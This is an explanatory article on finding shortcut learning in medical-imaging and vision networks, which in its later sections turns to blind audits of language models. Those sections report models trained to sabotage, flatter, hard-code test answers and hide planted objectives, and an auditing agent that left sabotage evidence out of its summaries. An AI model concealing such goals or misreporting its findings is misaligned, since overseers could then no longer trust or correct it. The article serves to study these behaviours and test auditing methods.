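An investigator can also use a *negative control*, a task for which the input should contain no legitimate evidence, so that success reveals a shortcut. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling published an example in 2024. They used more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of arthritis, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. They trained small standard image networks to predict from the X-rays whether a patient avoided refried beans, and whether a patient avoided beer.

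Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports that the networks reached an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Hill and colleagues think the networks found patterns in the knee images that go with diet. They don't attribute the results to chance or to a real link between knees and beer.

Some of these patterns came from differences between clinics and between X-ray machines. When the researchers tried to remove them, the networks picked up others. Hill calls this "pernicious" in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, a statement from the researchers' institution, and says a network could even learn to predict the year of an X-ray. He adds that "part of the problem is our own bias", because it is easy to presume that a model sees as people do.

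The network probably used both real anatomy and marks left by the X-ray machine. People who avoid beer may differ from those who drink it in sex, age and weight, and a knee X-ray contains some evidence of all three, so part of the 0.73 could come from anatomy. Using anatomy would still be a shortcut for predicting beer drinking, but in arthritis research a network that estimates a patient's weight from the knee is less worrying than one that recognises the clinic. The score alone doesn't show how much each kind of cue contributed.

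It also does not show that a network trained on the same X-rays for a medical purpose uses any of these cues. Hill and colleagues say that they have established only the potential for this. The scores are still useful for comparison. If a network predicted from these images whose arthritis would get worse, with an AUC of 0.70, its developers would have to explain why that score was evidence that it had learned medically relevant features, given that a network reached 0.73 when predicting beer drinking from the same images.

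Explanations would not necessarily have exposed the problem. The predictions about beans came with saliency maps. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a critique of the language people use about AI, calls these maps spurious. A map will highlight some part of the knee whatever the network has learned, and a reader who believed the task was possible could probably think of a reason why that part mattered.

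A negative control depends on the investigator's judgment about what a network should be unable to predict. Bean consumption is a safe choice because almost nobody believes that it leaves visible signs in a knee. If a network predicted a less absurd trait, such as a patient's income, researchers might disagree about whether it had used a shortcut or found a real relationship.

### X-rays from other hospitals

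The most common warning sign is a drop in accuracy at a new site. Testing at a new site is a shifted test in which the designer does not choose what changes. Another hospital has different machines, staff and patients, so a cue may stop working there even if nobody has thought of it.

Researchers often skip testing on outside data, or run an easy version of the test. The systematic review *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* found that only nine studies, or 27%, tested their models on independent data, and eight of those used the same second dataset. Another five claimed an outside test but only held back one site of the Osteoarthritis Initiative, whose sites all follow the same imaging protocol. Models tested on outside data consistently had lower AUCs than those tested internally.

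*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) shows how much can be revealed by testing a network on scans from a new site, and what such a test can miss. Early in the pandemic, developers of COVID-19 detectors often took all their positive chest X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues copied this design, with 408 positive scans collected mostly from figures in scientific papers and 112,120 negative scans from the NIH. Their networks did very well on new scans from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on scans from Spain's Valencia region.

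Networks trained on the Spanish scans also did well on new scans from the same source and badly on scans from the sources used to train the first networks. The researchers had expected the Spanish scans to make a safer training set, because the positives and negatives came from one region and the same research team had published both. But the negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, and the two groups dated from different periods.

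A fall in performance at a new site can have causes other than a shortcut. For example, X-rays that appear in scientific papers probably show clearer signs of disease than ordinary ones, so the Spanish positives may have been harder to identify. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19 in it. The gap remained, and it also remained when they used simpler networks.

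The fall in performance did not show which cues were responsible. To find candidates, the researchers used saliency maps and a pair of networks that redrew negative scans to look positive and vice versa. The redrawn scans differed from the originals in the lungs, which suggests that a network could learn some real signs of disease. They also differed at the edges of the image and in the letters that radiographers place on a scan to mark left and right.

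Once they had a candidate shortcut, they tested it directly by swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative scan. They compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. On the negative scan, the new marker multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 by about a million, and only four random patches raised them more. On the positive scan, it divided the odds by about 280, and no random patch lowered them more. This is strong evidence that the marker mattered in these two scans, but weaker evidence of how often markers decided the answer across thousands of others.

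A good score at a new hospital would not have shown that the networks had learned signs of disease, because some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues trained separate networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and these worked well at new hospitals too. If men make up a larger share of patients with COVID-19 than of patients without it at both sites, a detector can improve its score at both by recognising men. Patient positioning also differed between positive and negative scans in a similar way in the two data sets. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the half that remained at new hospitals came from sex or positioning.

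None of these tests is hard to run. Even so, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither report shortcut learning nor test for it. They reviewed 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 and analysed 37 in detail. When a typical paper in the field reports no shortcut, readers therefore can't assume that anyone looked for one.

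### Getting from an alarm to a candidate

After an alarm, the investigator needs a hypothesis about what the network is doing. The following methods generate one without a list of candidate shortcuts, but each still requires human judgement.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral relevance analysis | Heat maps for many pictures of one category | Clusters of similar heat maps | What a cluster has in common, and whether the network ought to use it |
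| Explaining similarity | Pairs of pictures that a model treats as alike | The patches that make them alike | Whether those patches are a good reason |
| Error grouping | Labelled test pictures and the network's answers | Groups of pictures with many errors | Which kind of picture the group stands for |
| Sparse autoencoder | A network's activations on many inputs | A long list of features | What each feature means, and whether it is harmless |

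### From heat maps to clusters

Looking at heat maps one at a time is slow, and a few reassuring maps prove little, because many pictures may not contain the misleading cue. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced *spectral relevance analysis*, or SpRAy, to examine all the heat maps together.

1. Make a heat map for every picture in a category. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's score for the category and divides it among the parts of the model, layer by layer, back to the pixels. The pixels' shares add up to the score.
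2. Shrink the maps if necessary, then measure how similar each one is to the others. Delzer and Bender give a common formula for the similarity of maps *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ, exp(−‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for very different ones. The value of σ sets how quickly it falls.
3. Treat the maps as points in a network of links, keeping only the links between near neighbours. From the strengths of the links, calculate a series of numbers called eigenvalues. A large gap after the first few suggests that the maps fall into separate clusters.
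4. Sort the maps into clusters, plot them, and look at the pictures in each one.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to a standard collection of 9,963 photographs and an older type of classifier that is not a neural network. They found four clusters of heat maps for horses. Heat maps in one cluster marked a horse and rider, and those in another marked wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The last two clusters marked a copyright tag in the corner, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

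About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag, and people had used the collection for years without noticing this. Removing the tag from a horse photograph greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" answer, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained for the same task had similar accuracy on horses, but its heat maps marked the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected its answer.

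The aeroplane case is better evidence than the famous horse case that SpRAy can find something unsuspected. In the horse case, the researchers had already seen the tag in individual heat maps, and the clusters confirmed what they knew. In the aeroplane case, the network needed square pictures, so a program filled in the borders of photographs that were not square. For aeroplanes, the filling was mostly plain blue sky, and the network learned to use it. The researchers had inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by hand without noticing this. SpRAy's unusually distinct clusters for aeroplanes led them to the borders, and changing the filling then strongly affected the network's answers.

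Lapuschkin and colleagues' claim that SpRAy summarises a classifier's strategies without human interaction is true of the clusters but not of their descriptions, which people wrote after looking at the pictures. The hurdles show how much depends on how people describe the clusters. A classifier that relies on hurdles will presumably do worse on horses in a field, just as one that relies on tags will do worse on photographs from another source. The paper's warnings are about the tag, however. Reliance on hurdles is easier to accept because hurdles are related to horses.

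In the paper's pinball example, the researchers also had to decide whether the strategy that the heat maps pointed to was cheating. A network learned to play a pinball computer game better than human players, but its heat maps barely highlighted the flippers. It had learned to nudge the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch forever. Lapuschkin and colleagues call this a rational choice if the aim is to score points, though a real pinball machine would soon have stopped the game.

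SpRAy also works better with some cues than with others. Delzer and Bender describe an easy case with handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red, where the heat maps fell cleanly into two clusters, one for colour and one for shape. A person's gender, as a misleading cue for hair colour, was much harder because it involves many small features, such as eyebrows, make-up and chin shape, and the maps don't divide as neatly. Pixel heat maps also can't easily separate two cues that occupy the same place, such as the texture and tint of a background. Maps from deeper layers of the network can help, though they are harder for people to read.

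### Models that learn without labels

The methods above start from a category such as "horse". Many current systems instead use classifiers built on a shared model that learned from pictures without category labels, so a shortcut in that model can reach every classifier built on it. *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2025) looks for such shortcuts by examining why a model treats two pictures as similar. It uses an existing extension of the heat-map method that divides the similarity among pairs of patches, one from each picture. The figures here are from the 2024 preprint, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*.

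They first built a COVID-19 detector on PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. The X-rays came from the NIH and from the same online collection that DeGrave and colleagues had used. The detector's accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over positive and negative scans. It got every NIH scan right, but its accuracy on the online collection was 75.2%. The test had only 25 negative scans from that collection, and the detector called ten of them (40%) positive.

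When the researchers examined pairs of positive scans, they found that the similarity came largely from writing on the images. Explaining the similarity didn't require knowing the source or the diagnosis. Scoring each source separately would also have revealed a problem, but only to someone who knew where each scan came from.

They found related problems in general-purpose models. CLIP treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because both had a logo in the corner. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, compared pictures of fish mainly by the people in them. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers built classifiers on the models and tested them on pictures where the cue no longer helped. The table includes an ordinary supervised network for comparison.

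| Task and changed test | Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy on the changed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks, with a logo added to every picture | CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| | SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| | Ordinary network | 83.8% | 83.2% |
| Fish, using only pictures with people | Barlow Twins | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| | SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| | CLIP | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| | Ordinary network | 86.2% | 84.2% |

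The result for trucks is convincing because the other models lost little accuracy, even though a logo covers part of the picture and might have made the task harder for any model. When the researchers removed the parts of an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text, its accuracy with logos rose to 85.0%. The result for fish is more mixed. Only Barlow Twins did much worse than the ordinary network, which also lost two points, so pictures with people may be somewhat harder in general.

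Kauffmann and colleagues also examined a simple detector of manufacturing faults, which compares a photograph of a product with photographs of good ones. They calculated how much of its decision came from coarse patterns and how much from fine detail, and found that it relied partly on fine detail unrelated to the faults. They then replaced the program that shrinks the photographs with a better one that smooths them slightly, and the share of faulty products the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Adding a slight blur to the detector's input almost eliminated the loss in its overall score.

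They trace these shortcuts more to the design of the models than to their data. CLIP learned by matching pictures to captions, and printed words in a picture help greatly with this. Reading them is arguably part of the intended rule for CLIP, and becomes a shortcut only when somebody uses the model to recognise trucks or diagnose a disease. So an auditor of a shared model has to guess what people will later use it for. The auditor also has to choose which pairs of pictures to examine, and may be satisfied after finding sensible explanations for a few of them.

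### Naming a group of errors

Another approach uses a program to group the network's similar mistakes. If a self-driving car's camera system misses stop signs mostly in snow, the program might put the snowy pictures together. Researchers call such groups *slices*. The user describes what the pictures in a slice have in common, and the description becomes a hypothesis about where the network fails.

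Most earlier evaluations tested only whether people could find a description that fitted the pictures. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, also checked whether the descriptions were true. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and chose five objects, including giraffes, skis and broccoli. Two leading grouping programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, each produced 20 groups, and the researchers made another 20 by picking errors at random. Fifteen computer science students with some background in machine learning each saw 12 groups of 20 pictures and wrote a hypothesis for every group.

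To test a hypothesis such as "the network misses broccoli on pizza", the researchers collected up to 40 pictures that fitted the description, whether or not the network had got them wrong. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these pictures was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for the object in general. They found at least 15 such pictures for 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

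| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Pictures that fitted the user's description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino was clearly better than random errors, since the difference for PlaneSpot could have been chance. Both programs made the groups easier to describe, but hypotheses that described a group well were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures fitted a user's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from the two programs.

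Johnson and colleagues suggest that one reason is that the programs look for groups with many errors, so a group may contain most of the snowy pictures the network got wrong and few of those it got right. A user who sees twenty failures in the snow naturally blames the snow, even if the network does just as well in snow as elsewhere. Testing a cow classifier only on cows in meadows, where every picture is a success, misleads in much the same way, because in both cases the pictures that would refute the hypothesis are missing. One participant asked to see other pictures from the data set to check a description, and Johnson and colleagues recommend tools that look for examples that contradict the user's hypothesis.

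The users also disagreed with each other. Three people saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups from the two programs. They gave three different descriptions for 30% of the groups. The program had chosen the pictures without relying on anyone's expectations, but each user still had to pick one property from the many that twenty photographs share. The researchers think that differences in prior knowledge may explain the disagreement, and that a team could benefit from comparing its members' descriptions.

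The 44 hypotheses that the researchers could not test described kinds of picture that were rare in the data, and an unnoticed shortcut is most likely to survive in rare conditions. Error grouping also examines only a model's mistakes. The pneumonia detector's reliance on which hospital a scan came from helped it on most scans from its own two hospitals, so much of what was wrong with it would have appeared among its correct answers.

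### Features without names

A *sparse autoencoder* looks for candidates inside the network. Any one of a language model's activations usually reflects many unrelated things. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the list of activations as a longer one in which nearly all the entries are zero, and then to reconstruct the original from it. If *x* is the original list, *z* the longer one and *x̂* the reconstruction, one version of training minimises

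‖*x̂* − *x*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large entries in *z*, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Because only a few entries can be active for any text, each tends to represent one recognisable thing. Researchers call these entries features, and examples include features for the Byzantine Empire, two-digit numbers between 10 and 20, and words that end in "it".

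These tools have had a mixed reception. In one large evaluation of 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used the tools' features did no better than classifiers that used the original activations. In another, asking a language model to mention a topic worked better than increasing the matching feature. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would give this research lower priority.

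*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that first appeared in 2025, argues that these evaluations tested the wrong use. In each one, the researchers already knew the concept and wanted to detect it or act on it. Direct methods do that well, and an autoencoder's features contain slightly less information than the activations because the reconstruction is imperfect. An autoencoder has an advantage when nobody knows which concept to look for, because it produces a list of concepts.

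In their main example, the researchers trained an autoencoder on news headlines, picked out the features that best predicted how many readers each headline attracted, and had a language model describe those features. The features it described included questions about how to do something and references to protest. More of these descriptions held up statistically than those from other automatic methods, and people rated them as more helpful.

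In an example closer to shortcut learning, researchers studied the ratings that developers use to train chatbots, looking for features that predicted which of two answers people preferred. People often preferred toxic answers and often rejected answers that stressed environmental sustainability. A model trained on these ratings could learn both preferences, and an auditor might well not have thought to test for the second.

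An investigator could look for a shortcut in a network in the same way, by picking the features that best predict the network's answers and reading their descriptions. Peng and colleagues propose using autoencoders for this and suggest medicine as one field where it might help. Their argument explains well why the published results differ, but it is mostly a way of sorting them. The positive examples don't test whether an autoencoder finds a shortcut that other methods miss. A feature that predicts the answer may also play no part in producing it, just as a probe can recover information that a network doesn't use. The investigator would therefore have to change the feature and see whether the answer changes.

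Naming the features carries the same risk as naming a group of errors. Researchers usually have a language model name a feature by comparing texts on which the feature is strongly active with others on which it is not. Peng and colleagues describe a way to check the name, which Johnson and colleagues' participants lacked. A language model marks which texts in a further set contain the named concept, and the researcher compares these marks with the feature's actual values. This would reveal, for example, if a feature called "protest" were inactive on half of the texts about protests. The researcher can then set the feature aside and test the concept directly on the data.

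No such check can establish whether a correctly named feature is harmless. Autoencoders trained on speeches in the US Congress have produced features for tax cuts for the wealthy and for North Dakota and its communities. Suppose a network uses both features to predict a speaker's party. The North Dakota feature helps because the state has few members of Congress, so a speech about its towns strongly suggests who is speaking. If the designers wanted to measure how partisan a speech is, this is a shortcut, and it will fail when a seat passes to the other party. If they only wanted to label old speeches by party, it may be acceptable. An investigator who assumed that the network understood political arguments might see "North Dakota" in a list of several thousand features, take it to be about farm subsidies, and overlook the shortcut.

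## Whether blinded investigators find rules they were not told about

Researchers can use planted rules to measure how often investigators overlook an unintended one. One party trains a rule into a network, another investigates the network without knowing the rule, and a judge checks whether the findings match the rule. The blinded users who rated dog-breed classifiers were in a similar position, but they could only look at the explanations on their screens. In a *blind audit* of a language model, the investigators choose their own questions and experiments.

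A test of auditors needs harmless models as well as harmful ones, because an auditor who flags every model will catch all the harmful ones. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used two harmless models and three trained to sabotage their developer's work without hiding it. A researcher working with an AI auditing agent classified all five correctly. The agent's summaries and scores alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but left them out when it summarised thousands of conversations.

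### One motive behind dozens of habits

Later games largely follow one Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Their target had a single hidden motive, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that scores their answers. Marks and colleagues first trained the target on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences while concealing why.

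Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Access to the training data seems to have mattered a great deal. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that interpretability tools had helped in earlier audits of this kind by leading auditors to the data that caused the behaviour. An auditor without that data might notice chocolate in an omelette and a dozen other odd habits but never see what connects them.

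People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers therefore began using AI agents as auditors. One of the agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) found seven of ten behaviours planted in test models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a version of the same task. Some agents could search only the text from the target's initial training, which included the invented documents. Others could also search the data from later training, when developers teach a model how to behave. The agents with less data did better. According to the researchers, the agents strongly expected the fault to come from later training and mostly searched there when they could. Those with only the initial text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

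### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

Testing auditing methods on one model can't show which methods work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained each behaviour into a model using either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

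The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Its instructions were to find the planted behaviour, which revealed that there was one. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them matched. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 64 runs per behaviour.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
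|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Other ways of prompting the target, which the agent had to work itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same methods, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Records of conversations from a preset list of scenarios | 30.9% |
| A change to the target's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tool, with a success rate of 58.0%, had the second model write varied pieces of text for the target to continue. It raised success to over 80% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, perhaps partly because continuing a document resembles their training. It helped much less on models that had learned from conversations, and the benefit largely disappeared when those models had also been given the more effective training against confession. Nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary chat on the models with that combination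 of training.

These percentages depend on a fairly generous scoring rule, since the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. All 56 models also have a planted behaviour, so the scores do not show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

### How a list of scenarios steered the search

The preset list came from Petri, a program that turns short descriptions of situations into long test conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 106 of its standard descriptions on each model and saved the 50 conversations that Petri scored as most concerning or bizarre. The investigator could read these and still question the model.

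| Planted behaviour | Found with ordinary chat | Found with Petri's conversations as well |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users even when they are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |

Petri's conversations run over many turns, which gives a model more chances to give in to a mistaken user. But its standard scenarios mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage and were not meant to cover every behaviour. The gain and the loss in the table almost cancel out, so the drop in the overall success rate, from 35.5% to 30.9%, must come from the other twelve behaviours.

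The list hurt the agents' investigations, although it didn't stop them from asking about animals. Agents that read the summaries of Petri's conversations asked the model only about a third as many questions as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without the list almost never raised. Language models tend to test cases that fit their current guess, and the list gave these agents a guess to start from.

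Auditors should probably investigate freely and write down their ideas before they see a checklist. AuditBench did not test that order.

### Evidence that did not become a hypothesis

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence when tested separately but did not help the agent, a problem they call the *tool-to-agent gap*. The gap arose partly because the agent left tools unused. In two thirds of the runs in which it was able to have the target continue a text, it never did. The second model, which wrote varied prompts, helped largely because it did this work for the agent.

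Other tools produced misleading evidence. Models adjusted to be more honest often reported faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. An investigator that does not know what to look for has difficulty dismissing such false reports.

The agent also failed when it had good evidence. One model, when given an unsolvable programming problem, wrote code that returned the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder showed active features for the format of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tried an unsolvable problem. Another model became more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy, a familiar fault in chatbots.

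Sheshadri and colleagues explain that checking whether evidence supports a hypothesis is easier than coming up with the right one. A researcher who knows the answer can see at once that a feature for programming contests is relevant, but the agent saw it as one item in a long list, and it fitted many harmless explanations.

Sometimes a tool did give the agent the idea it was missing. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, presumably because it had no reason to say that it worked at Anthropic. When a tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they were from Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. Of the two versions with the weaker training against confession, it succeeded in 15 of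 16 runs on one and 14 of 16 on the other. None of the tools that used the model's activations helped with this behaviour.

A better agent might close much of this gap, since Haiku 4.5 is now well behind the best models. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how a tool presents its results may matter less as agents improve.

### The method of planting

Differences within AuditBench suggest that a rule can be easy or hard to find depending on how researchers planted it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this more carefully in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. Within each quirk, they adjusted the training so that the models displayed it about equally often, because a model with a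 stronger quirk might be easier to audit.

One of their tools was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A second model, which was not told the quirk, tried to identify it from the oracle's answers and was right 41.1% of the time on average. The average was 16.3% for models that had instead learned the quirk from another quirky model's output. It was 10.8% when the researchers added the quirk during a stage of a model's normal training, which is probably closer to how a natural fault arises.

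Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual planting methods leave extra traces because the training text is so unnatural, so an auditor may be detecting the planting as much as the rule. The tools also generally worked best when they could compare the model with a copy from before planting, which auditors of real systems often don't have. These models have only about a billion weights each, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger ones. Still, a tool's success on one set of planted rules seems to be weak evidence that it will succeed on another, even when the quirk is the same.

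### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, study ordinary models with nothing planted in them. Their program, CHIVE, looks for strange behaviour and then tries to find its cause by changing the prompt.

1. **Sample.** Run a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 answers to each.
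2. **Screen.** Have another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the answers and pick out unexpected behaviour. The behaviour must appear in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt. The screening model also writes a yes-or-no question that decides whether a new answer shows the behaviour, and this question stays fixed from then on.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour occurs. It does this roughly 10 to 15 times, testing rival explanations as well as its favourite.
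4. **Verify.** A judge reads the record and scores how well the experiments support the explanation. Only investigations with high scores go into the evaluation.

In one case, a user asked the model Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than the first input, then adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

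The names "upper" and "lower" also produced the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Gemma apparently relied on what the names suggested instead of working through the calculation. This would do no harm in most programs, because programmers usually name their inputs sensibly. The original prompt was in effect an accidental cue-conflict test, because its input names suggested a different calculation from the one it specified.

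CHIVE found many other causes of this kind. For example, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the prompt instead said "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. Each investigation cost about one or two dollars, so researchers can run thousands.

The explanations may still be wrong or incomplete. Karvonen and colleagues do not treat them as established and rely only on the measured effect of each edit. The figures of 26 and 1 are facts about Gemma's answers, but the explanation that it was misled by the names is an interpretation that further edits could overturn.

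### Three tools that did not help

Karvonen and colleagues used these measured effects to test interpretability tools. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. In some runs it could also consult a tool up to five times, either an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a *natural language autoencoder*. In the last, one copy of a model describes an activation in words and another reconstructs the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction.

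The table shows the results for 1,294 edits to prompts for Gemma. The scores are AUCs, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

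No tool improved any predictor's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. The result was the same for a second target model. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 work overnight to improve the tools' instructions and settings, without success.

The tools did influence the predictors. They changed Opus's answer on 8% to 16% of the edits, but the changes hurt its predictions about as much as they helped. In one task, Gemma had to look up information on the streaming site Twitch, and it chose a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated function, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. Opus leaned slightly towards this explanation after reading the conversation. But xqc is a famous streamer, and when the natural language autoencoder produced descriptions about famous streamers, Opus wrongly concluded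 that the default did not matter.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Karvonen and colleagues checked 479 edits that had changed a behaviour and found an explicit statement of cause for only three. The predictor had to infer the connection, and it could often do that just as well from the conversation.

This may explain why similar tools have done better on planted rules. A planted quirk often shows up in the activations as something that doesn't belong there, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. When Gemma misreads a function because of its input names, nothing looks out of place because the names are already visible in the text.

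Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge limits to this result. Anyone who can edit the prompt can see what the edit does without a tool, so their test is a proxy for harder questions that no edit can settle. They did not let the predictor alter the target's activations, because that would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. They also kept mainly behaviours with concrete causes, although including the rest did not improve the tools' results. They did not test methods that trace circuits or examine weights, which might do better.

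Training models on these experiments to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour raised their accuracy to about that of Opus reading the same conversations. But another model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour equally well, so there was no sign that a model had special knowledge of its own rules.

### Whether the tools supply new hypotheses

People who use these tools often say they are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, which other methods can then test. Karvonen and colleagues took four cases from the paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, described each behaviour to two older models without mentioning the cause, and asked for the five most likely explanations. They did this ten times with each model. The table shows how often the cause reported in the paper came first, or among the first three.

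| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first | Opus 4.5, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignores a wrong result from a calculator | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeats a wrong answer after working out the right one | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

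There are only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have affected their wording. But the original paper supports the general point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they already suspected, before using the tool, that a memorised mistake caused the repeated wrong answers. The couplet case repeated an earlier published study, which had shown that a model chooses its rhyme in advance. Three of the four people who wrote the critical paper also worked on the tool, so hostility to it is unlikely to explain their criticism.

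The best evidence for the tool comes from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt written entirely in English. The tool's descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the reply began, and before the word "vodka", the only obvious clue in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the behaviour. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found examples of this.

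Opus 4.1 could have proposed this explanation without the tool, but only as one of five, and someone would still have had to choose which to investigate first. The tool gave the researchers a reason to start with the translated prompts. Karvonen and colleagues likewise think choosing among hypotheses deserves more attention. They expect a leading model could usually name roughly the right cause of a strange behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses, though they have not tested this widely.

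That seems to conflict with AuditBench, where the agent's main difficulty was thinking of the right hypothesis, but the tasks are different. CHIVE's investigator starts with a particular strange answer and has to explain it, while AuditBench's agent has to discover what is strange about the model. Someone checking a network for shortcuts usually faces the second task.

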